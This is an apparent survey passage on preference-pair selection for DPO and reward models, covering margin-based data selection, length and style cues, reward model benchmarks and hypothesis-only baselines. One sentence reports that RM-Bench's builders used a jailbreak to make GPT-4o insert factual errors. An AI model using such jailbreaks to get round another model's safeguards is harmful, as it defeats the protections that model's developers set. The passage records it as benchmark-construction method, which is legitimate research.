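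Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute every pair's margin under an existing DPO model and train a new model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. The validation loss that Gao and colleagues use is the ordinary DPO loss, which falls whenever the margin rises. With the same scoring model, both teams would therefore rank the pairs in the same order of difficulty, but Gao and colleagues would discard the small-margin pairs that Qi, Xu and Jin keep.

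The two papers use different scoring models, however. Gao and colleagues train theirs on the dataset itself, so the models learn its cues and give a high loss to pairs that contradict them. Qi, Xu and Jin use an already trained Llama-3 model, which may not have learned the same cues.

Qi, Xu and Jin favor hard pairs, arguing that small margins produce large updates. But negative margins produce even larger ones, and because their method ranks pairs by signed margin, the pairs that the scoring model ranks the wrong way round come first. If that model gets even a tenth of the dataset wrong, every selected pair has a negative margin. Their argument also applies to the margins of the model being trained, which all start at zero in a new DPO run, whatever another model's margins were.

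The method works reasonably well anyway. Qi, Xu and Jin trained reward models with two billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench:

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Easy-pair method, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

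The hardest tenth beats a random tenth every time, but the full dataset still does best on three of the four. The comparison with the easy-pair method is limited evidence, because Gao and colleagues recommend keeping half of UltraFeedback and warn that training on too few easy pairs exposes a model to only the simplest cases.

On Chat-Hard, the category of trickier chat comparisons, training on the hardest tenth of Skywork gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for a random tenth and 68.9% for all the pairs. The hardest tenth also beat a random tenth in this category for the other three datasets, as one would expect if hard pairs include many counterexamples to cues. Reasoning accuracy on Skywork fell from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the hardest tenth, but a random tenth did about as badly, so the drop is probably due to the smaller dataset rather than the choice of pairs.

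Qi, Xu and Jin checked whether their method just selects long text. Training on the longest tenth of Skywork gave 73.0%, compared with 75.9% for their method. However, this baseline selects pairs with long responses, so it doesn't test for a length cue, which depends on which response in a pair is longer.

With DPO, training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 that was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random tenth. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of one such score is about 1.4 points. All four differences are in the same direction, so the benefit may well be real, but it is small.

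### Making the gap wider

Both of those studies select from pairs that already exist. Developers who sample many responses per prompt can instead choose the gap between the two responses in a pair, and they usually make it as wide as possible by pairing the best response with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this method stops working as the number of samples grows. As the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200, with a reward model scoring them, results for two Llama-3-8B and two Mistral-7B models mostly fluctuated or got worse.

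To find out why, they took 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) on either side of it. Seven positions give 21 possible pairings, and they trained each of the four models on all of them. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was the best of the 200:

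| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| $\mu$ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

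Very close pairs gave by far the worst results. With the rejected response at $\mu+2\sigma$, the training loss hardly fell, probably because the two responses differed too little or because the reward model ranked them almost arbitrarily. The widest gap always did worse than the next widest, and it also produced the lowest training loss. *More is Less* reported the same pattern for GPT-4o's answers.

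Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The problem may also be that the worst of 200 responses is often very unusual. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 5 samples is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7. A model that learns to avoid text it would write once in 200 attempts has learned little about its ordinary mistakes. The remedy Xiao and colleagues use fits either explanation. They take the best of all the samples as the chosen response but the worst of only 5 as the rejected one, and performance then improves as the number of samples grows.

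*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar optimum with a different method. A language model scored responses from 0 to 9, and pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave the best results. Across several benchmarks, they beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points on average and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points, so the easiest pairs performed worst.

He and colleagues also tested pairs that are easy because of who wrote them. In the normal mixture, each pair had one response from the model in training and one from another model, and either could win. Training on this mixture gave an average score of 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average was 23.4 when the model's own response always won and 15.9 when it always lost, slightly below the model's 16.9 before DPO. They think that the fixed labels let the models learn superficial patterns, and that always rejecting the model's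 own responses also suppresses its way of writing.

### Weak responses against weaker ones

Preference pairs with a fixed label can still improve a model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters, on pairs in which the chosen response always came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Neither Qwen model is clearly better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them, raised it to 63.0.

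All of these pairs can be separated by source. The labels were also imperfect, since only 80.5% of them matched GPT-4o's. But when Geng and colleagues relabeled the pairs with GPT-4o, the average was 62.9, no better than before.

The fixed label may have worked here and not for He and colleagues because the two Qwen models belong to one family and probably write alike, so more of the difference between them may be in quality. Also, neither response came from the model being trained, whereas the worst results in *More is Less* and in *AIR* both came from pairs that put the model's own text on the rejected side. The benchmarks matter too, because they mostly test knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, where a stylistic side effect would hardly show.

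Geng and colleagues call their idea delta learning: the difference between two responses can point toward better ones even if both are poor. They prove a version of it for logistic regression. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the weights of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher point in the correct direction, with 1 for perfect. Let $e$ be how far the difference between the teachers points toward the student's existing error. With enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student very probably improves if

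$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2} > \alpha_0\, e$$

A student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ is right about 80% of the time, and teachers with values of 0.5 and 0.3 are right about 67% and 60% of the time. Training on these teachers improves the student as long as $e$ is below 0.15. For randomly chosen teachers in many dimensions, $e$ is close to zero, but it might not be when the teachers differ by a cue such as answer length. If the student already overrates long answers and the better teacher's answers are always longer, the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's error.

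Their simplest experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs that differed only in the number of sections with bold headings, three in the chosen response and two in the rejected one. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 such sections per answer. Afterwards it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. When the labels were reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both responses had three sections, it wrote 6.1. The experiment counts as a success because headings were the intended criterion. If the dataset had been meant to teach honesty and headings were only an incidental cue, the same pairs would have ruined the model's answers by filling them with headings.

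Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets of paired responses from Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved as the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as those of the model being trained, better ones added little. Training did harm in two cases, both of which paired chosen responses from Qwen's 72B model with rejected ones from another large model, 32B or 14B. Both responses were then much better than the trained model's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Average gaps well above 0.55 did no harm. This doesn't contradict the findings of Xiao and colleagues or He and colleagues, who picked out individual pairs with extreme gaps.

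Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. They started from the same Tülu model and ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by a reward model's score. When the chosen response was the best of the five, changing the rejected one from the worst to the second-best lowered the length-controlled win rate from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the rejected response was the worst, changing the chosen one from the best to the second-worst lowered the win rate from 36.5% to 25.8%. In another test, widening the quality gap between the responses by changing only the rejected ones added 0.8 points in one case and 1.4 in another. Better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7 to 9 points.

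As with the ideal reward score for two independent sources, their ideal DPO policy depends on the ratio between the distribution of chosen responses, $\pi_w$, and that of rejected ones, $\pi_l$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They infer that one shouldn't expect a DPO model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. That holds at $\beta = 1$ if the rejected responses come from the reference model, because the solution is then $\pi_w$. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 1,024. The formula therefore allows the overshoot that Geng and colleagues observed, for headings as well as quality.

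The two papers still differ on how much the quality of the chosen response matters. Pan and colleagues found their large effects on AlpacaEval, but on mathematics and general knowledge, the same change in the chosen response made a difference of only 1 to 3 points. Part of the AlpacaEval effect may arise because the reward model that sorted the responses and the benchmark's judge give high scores to similar kinds of responses.

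### The margins to report beside accuracy

An easy pair is one the model ranks correctly by a wide margin using some feature it has learned. That feature may be the intended criterion, and even pairs with an obvious cue can improve a model, as the Qwen pairs did. But a pair being easy isn't evidence that its label is right for the intended reason, or that the model would rank it correctly without the cue.

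Accuracy also hides how easy the pairs were, so developers should publish a histogram of the held-out margins with it. The raw size of the margins means little, because they grow with training. Dividing each by the median makes runs comparable. Here are two invented reward models, each with 100% accuracy on 200 pairs:

| Margin divided by the median | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 pairs | 0 pairs |
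| 0 to 0.25 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46 | 100 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 38 | 96 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 30 | 4 |
| Above 2 | 32 | 0 |

Model 1's margins were small on some pairs and large on others, as one would expect if the responses differ in honesty by varying amounts. Model 2 had the same margin on nearly every pair, and none of its margins were small. A feature that is either present or absent, such as authorship, would produce this pattern, but so would a legitimate yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a program runs.

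Model 1 could also be relying on length, because length differences vary from pair to pair too. A second histogram can help check this by separating pairs in which the chosen response is longer from pairs in which it is shorter. If the margins are much larger in the first group, length is probably contributing to the score. If the second group is empty, the test set can't show whether the model depends on length.

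Gao and colleagues present the larger test margins of their models as a sign of more robust rewards, but a model that relies more heavily on a cue would also have larger margins on test pairs that contain it. It is more informative to check whether margins are larger on pairs with a stronger true preference. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring this by the correlation between the absolute sizes of the predicted and true gaps, which can be zero even for a model that ranks every pair correctly. The true gaps are known only in artificial data, but with several votes per pair, developers can at least check whether unanimous pairs have larger margins than contested ones.

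## What critics found in reward model benchmarks

Developers usually choose a ready-made reward model by comparing candidates on a public benchmark. These benchmarks are also sets of preference pairs, often built with the recipes described earlier, so they can contain the same cues as training data.

### RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Earlier test sets came from human votes, and disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to 60–70%. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a definite reason for the label, such as a bug or a factual error, so that a good reward model could rank all of them correctly.

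RewardBench contains 2,985 response pairs in four sections, mostly from existing evaluations. In 290 of the 358 Chat pairs, a stronger language model (such as GPT-4 Turbo) wrote the chosen response and a weaker one (such as Alpaca 7B) wrote the rejected response. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, of which 319 are adversarial, often with a rejected response that reads well but answers a slightly different question. In Safety, the reward model should prefer a refusal in 490 pairs and an answer in the other 250, where the prompt only sounds dangerous. Reasoning has 984 pairs of correct and buggy programs and 447 pairs of maths solutions.

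The overall score is the average of the four sections, and maths and code count equally within Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues also added older sets of human votes at half weight, but the averages below exclude them.

The Chat section was close to solved from the start. Tülu 2, an open model, scored 97.5% on it at both seven billion and seventy billion parameters, so the section couldn't distinguish the two sizes. The best model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM, averaged 90.8% across the four sections. By July 2024, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had reached 92.2%, and the model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* later reached 94.1%. The gain from ArmoRM to Nemotron came entirely from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.1%, while accuracy on the other three sections stayed level or fell.

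### A length rule for each category

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, a Google paper about models that judge text, checked RewardBench for simple cues. They counted how often the preferred response was the longer one. The last column of the table is the score of a rule that always picks the longer response, or always the shorter one, whichever works better in that category:

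| Category | Longer response preferred | Best length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Safety | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| Math | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Coding | 35.7% | 64.3% |

With RewardBench's weighting, this rule would average about 72%, more than the 64.5% that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored as a judge. But applying the rule requires knowing which category a pair belongs to. A maths problem is easy to recognise, whereas a Chat prompt may look much like a Chat Hard prompt. Picking the longer response in both categories would lower the average to 61%, and picking the shorter response everywhere would lower it to 57%.

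Length therefore can't explain overall scores above 90%. It could explain most of a high score on Math, where choosing by length alone is right on more than 90% of pairs.

Vu and colleagues also found words that hint at which response is preferred. "Sorry" appeared nearly 23% more often in the preferred Safety responses than in the others. In Math, words such as "I", "can", "need" and "find" occurred mostly in rejected solutions. The Safety section offers some protection against this shortcut, because a model that always preferred refusals would be right on only the 490 pairs that call for one, or 66%. Math has no comparable group of pairs in which the word cue points to the wrong answer.

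Developers can also raise a score by tuning their models on the benchmark. Vu and colleagues openly chose one model's mix of training tasks by checking how each task changed its RewardBench score, because RewardBench has no separate development set. The model scored 87.0%, compared with 86.0% for their standard model, which used about 25 times as much training data. In early experiments, they saw only weak correlations between RewardBench scores and results on their other tests.

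Others may have done the same without reporting it. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, and found that they correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for models the team had trained itself. They suspect that some developers had optimised for the first version. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also suggest that overfitting may explain some of the progress on standard benchmarks.

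### Human solutions in the maths pairs

RewardBench's maths pairs each contain a correct solution written by a human and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, objected that the solutions differ in more than correctness. Humans often skip steps, so their solutions are shorter and less detailed. A model can therefore rank the pairs by telling human text from machine text, as with self-play fine-tuning.

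RewardMATH, the critics' replacement for RewardBench's maths pairs, gives the reward model one correct solution and nine incorrect ones from various language models. The correct solution is GPT-4's rewrite of a human-written solution, which removes most of the difference in style between correct and incorrect solutions. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others. According to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on maths models, accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs exceeds 95%, while most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

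Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to win nine comparisons instead of one. A model that wins 95% of single comparisons would win all nine 63% of the time if its errors were independent, and more often if they clustered on the same problems. The rest of the drop, from at least 63% to about 30%, must come from the solutions themselves. They may be harder to tell apart, or they may lack a cue the models relied on.

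Changes in how models rank are better evidence of a cue, because a stricter format alone should leave the order roughly the same. On the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a 1.4-billion-parameter model is among the best on RewardBench's maths pairs but scores lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Such a small model is unlikely to have been among the best judges of mathematics, and it may have preferred terse solutions.

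The project page also cites findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's maths pairs, are incorrect. Those annotations mostly concern single steps, so the share of mislabelled pairs may not be 20%. If it were, a judge that always picked the correct solution would score only about 80%, well below 95%.

Scores on RewardMATH seem to depend on mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and found a correlation of 0.83 between how well they solved problems and how well they judged solutions on RewardMATH. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.97.

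### RM-Bench's style grid

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove authorship as a cue by having GPT-4o write both responses in most pairs. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each prompt and used automatic checks to pick one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. The main exceptions are 284 safety pairs in which GPT-4o refuses and an uncensored Llama model gives the harmful answer.

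They then produced every response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| Chosen response | Rejected: short | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
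| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The hard comparisons are the cue-reversed pairs, in which the less elaborate response is the correct one. A model that always picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Of the twenty with the best averages, thirteen scored below 50% on hard comparisons. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on them, with 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Scores this far below chance mean that the style misled the model, because a model that couldn't tell which answer was right would score about 50%.

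*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) later described a new series of reward models trained on a much larger set of curated preference pairs. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on an older public dataset, then tried to remove the model's bias by giving some training pairs more weight.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
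| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024 results) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Qwen3) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |

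The two Skywork-V2 models have almost the same accuracy on easy comparisons, but the larger one is 15 points better on hard ones. A benchmark made only of easy comparisons would not show most of this improvement. The larger model also has higher normal accuracy, so it is probably better at judging content and not just less influenced by style.

Reweighting had a different effect on the Gemma model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while normal accuracy barely changed. The model's preference for elaborate answers had weakened, but it was no better at detecting errors. This is close to the result Wang and colleagues intended, because they chose the weights to make the model worse on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and better on its hard ones. On RewardBench 2, which they didn't use as a target, the score fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

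SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy among Liu and colleagues' top twenty models, but it does worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones, which suggests a bias toward plain answers. That bias can produce a high score on hard comparisons, where the style cues favor the wrong answer. A model unaffected by style should score about the same on all three difficulty levels.

The grid doesn't remove every cue. In chat, the detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens when chosen and 406 when rejected, so the shorter answer may still tend to be right at the normal level. The Llama model's harmful answers could also reveal the right choice in the 284 safety pairs, and safety had by far the highest scores (95.7% for the leading model). But a refusal and harmful instructions differ so plainly in content that a model wouldn't need a cue to tell them apart.

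Liu and colleagues also compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same data. On four datasets, the DPO models' average accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher. This seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that implicit rewards depend more on specific words. But the averages mix easy and hard comparisons, so they don't show which type of model relies less on style.

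### Preference Proxy Evaluations and advice for builders

Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, also avoids authorship cues in its correctness pairs, because one language model writes all the responses to a prompt. Malik and colleagues criticise it for taking its prompts from five well-known tests, including MATH and the science benchmark GPQA. Developers use the same tests to evaluate finished language models, so they may already have trained on the questions. Malik and colleagues also object to the half of the benchmark that uses human votes, because it treats subjective preferences as the target.

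*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* recommends minimising every difference between chosen and rejected responses except correctness, comparing many responses per prompt, and using responses from a variety of models. The first and last recommendations can conflict, because the model that wrote a response can hint at whether it was chosen unless each model appears about equally often among the chosen and rejected responses.

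### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people had put to chatbots and that nobody had published before. In most of the benchmark, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. The six domains differ in how the team produced the incorrect responses:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the incorrect responses |
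|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary mistakes, plus errors that a system prompt asked for |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Ordinary responses that break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary wrong answers |
| Safety | 450 | Responses that comply when the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones |

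The Ties domain also tests margins. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be bigger than the gap between the best and worst right ones. Suppose a model gives "red" a score of 5, "green" a score of 1 and "brown" a score of 0.5. The ranking is correct, but the gap between "red" and "green", which are equally good answers, is 4, while the gap between "green" and the wrong answer is only 0.5.

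Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. As with RewardMATH, some of the drop comes from comparing the correct response with more alternatives. A model that prefers the correct response in 92% of single comparisons would rank it above three alternatives only 78% of the time if its errors were independent.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, reported higher scores with Eval-Skill, a method that gives a language model written instructions for judging. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the instructions after seeing 100 labelled examples from each domain, and Yue and colleagues tested it on the remaining prompts. They left out Ties, so the averages here cover the other five domains:

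| Judge or reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 42.5% | 62.8% | 93.3% | 96.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | 69.1% | 45.0% | 70.7% | 68.0% | 88.6% | 68.3% |
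| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Eval-Skill | 84.4% | 76.1% | 84.7% | 96.4% | 92.3% | 86.8% |

On RewardBench, the same judge with Eval-Skill scored 93.75%, about level with the best results of 2024.

Eval-Skill didn't change DeepSeek's weights, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. In precise instruction following, the instructions probably told it to apply the intended criterion, which puts the stated rule ahead of general quality. This result is less certain than the others because only 60 prompts remained for testing.

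The jump in Safety from 68.0% to 96.4% is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues describe each Safety item as one refusal and three compliant answers. If every item follows that pattern, always picking the refusal would give a perfect score, and a judge could learn to do that from far fewer than 100 examples.

### How to measure saturation

A benchmark can stop being useful even without a perfect score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can reach. If the top models are indistinguishable but well short of the ceiling, they call it stagnation. Their saturation index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best $s_5$:

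$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\big(s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)\big)/n^{\alpha}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items. $R$ is the gap between the scores divided by its standard error, so $S$ is close to 1 when noise could explain the gap and close to 0 when it couldn't. In ordinary statistics $\alpha$ would be 1, but Akhtar and colleagues use 0.5 so that a few benchmarks with very large test sets don't dominate the results.

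The index gives these values for two domains of RewardBench 2, using the five best scores in each among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list:

| Domain | Best score | Fifth best | $S$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ | $S$ at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 98.4% | 96.6% | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3% | 54.4% | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Focus is closer to saturation at either setting, but whether it counts as saturated depends on $\alpha$. At 0.5, the 495 Focus prompts count as only 22 in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1. The order of their benchmarks stayed mostly the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, on a scale from very low to very high.

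The finding that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks are saturated therefore depends partly on this setting. The comparisons between benchmarks are probably more reliable. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule out a benefit.

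The index uses only the scores, so it can't show why they are high. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can mean models have solved the task, provided the benchmark was valid. Testing the validity of preference pairs means checking whether something other than the intended criterion separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEAL* that coarse scoring partly causes saturation, and that a saturated benchmark may still contain useful information. They took eight models with nearly equal scores on each of four benchmarks, including the maths set GSM8K, and had a language model compare their answers in a knockout tournament. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from comparing every pair of answers, and used less than half as many model calls. But both rankings relied on the same kind of judge, so any bias towards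 longer answers could appear in both. Finer scoring also wouldn't fix a reward model benchmark in which a strong cue reveals the preferred answer.

### Whether Focus measures ability

Focus and Math show how to look for the cause of a high score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores highest on Math among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, as expected of a strong general model. But it scores lowest on Focus, although it should be able to tell whether a response answers the question.

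Focus scores also depend heavily on the training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Tülu model on two preference datasets. Accuracy on Focus was 71.3% with the Tülu 3 data and 93.7% with the Skywork data. Switching from Tülu 3 to Skywork lowered accuracy on Math by less than two points and on Factuality by more than eleven.

Larger models did worse on Focus. In all three cases where Malik and colleagues report results for both sizes with the same training data, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Factuality and lowered Focus:

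| Base model and training data | Factuality, 8B | Factuality, 70B | Focus, 8B | Focus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, Tülu 3 data | 74.3% | 79.6% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Tülu, both datasets | 73.3% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama Instruct, both datasets | 74.3% | 81.3% | 90.7% | 86.5% |

One explanation is that responses to the altered prompts differ in style from responses to the original prompts, and that the Skywork data teaches models to prefer the style of the latter. Malik and colleagues manually checked their method of producing these responses, but not every item. Other explanations are more innocent. The Skywork data may contain more examples of off-topic answers, which would teach the intended criterion. Gemini's result may also reflect the different procedure for testing language models as judges.

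Hiding the prompts would help decide between these explanations. The rejected Focus responses are reasonable answers to a different question, so they should be impossible to recognise without the prompt. If a response-only baseline scored well above 25%, the responses themselves would contain a cue.

### What easy pairs are still good for

A subset that nearly every model passes can still expose a broken one. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 53.6% on RewardBench's Chat section, barely better than guessing, despite scoring 90.4% on Reasoning. UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal on only 18% of the prompts that asked for dangerous information. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, preferring the refusal on 93% of those prompts but the helpful answer on only 41.6% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Lambert and colleagues recommend the Safety section as a quick check for both faults, especially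 for DPO models, which need no further reinforcement learning before release.

RewardBench may also rank models better than its cues suggest, at least if the models weren't tuned for it. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores and 0.98 with RM-Bench scores. Correlations this high are easier to reach when a group includes both poor and good models, and they don't show that RewardBench can separate two good ones.

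If the labels are right, a model that has fully learned the intended criterion will score well on an easy subset whether or not the pairs contain a cue. A low score therefore shows that the model hasn't fully learned the criterion and can't use a cue to compensate.

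## Tests that hide part of the input

One way to look for a cue is to remove something the task should require, such as the prompt, and train a classifier on what is left. If the classifier still predicts most of the labels, the remaining text must contain cues to them. Researchers developed this method for natural language inference (NLI), an older task in which a system compares two sentences.

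### Hypotheses without premises

An NLI system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only counts of words and adjacent word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

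The crowdworkers often contradicted a caption with a word like "nobody" or "no", and produced entailments by replacing "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose example used the words "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and a purpose clause for neutral.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may come from doubtful labels, which are more common among examples that any classifier gets wrong. The model still scored well above chance on the second group, so it must have used the premise to some extent.

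*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) repeated the test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them. On one dataset, it scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published result with the premise was 80.6%. On DPR, it scored 50%, no better than guessing, even though DPR's hypotheses repeat almost the whole premise.

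The closest precedent for preference pairs is the Story Cloze task, which Poliak and colleagues also describe. In this task, a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. In 2017, Roy Schwartz and colleagues got the best results at the time with a linear classifier that ignored the story and used features of the endings' writing style.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns. A cue that separates one pair of sources may therefore separate other pairs too.

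### Five baselines for preference pairs

In preference data, the prompt corresponds to the premise. A response-only baseline gives each response a score $s(y)$ and is trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on $s(y^+) - s(y^-)$. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. All pairs with the same prompt should go on the same side of the split, or the baseline may score well by memorizing training responses. It makes sense to start with the simplest baseline and give each later baseline more of the text, because the point where accuracy jumps shows what kind of cue is present.

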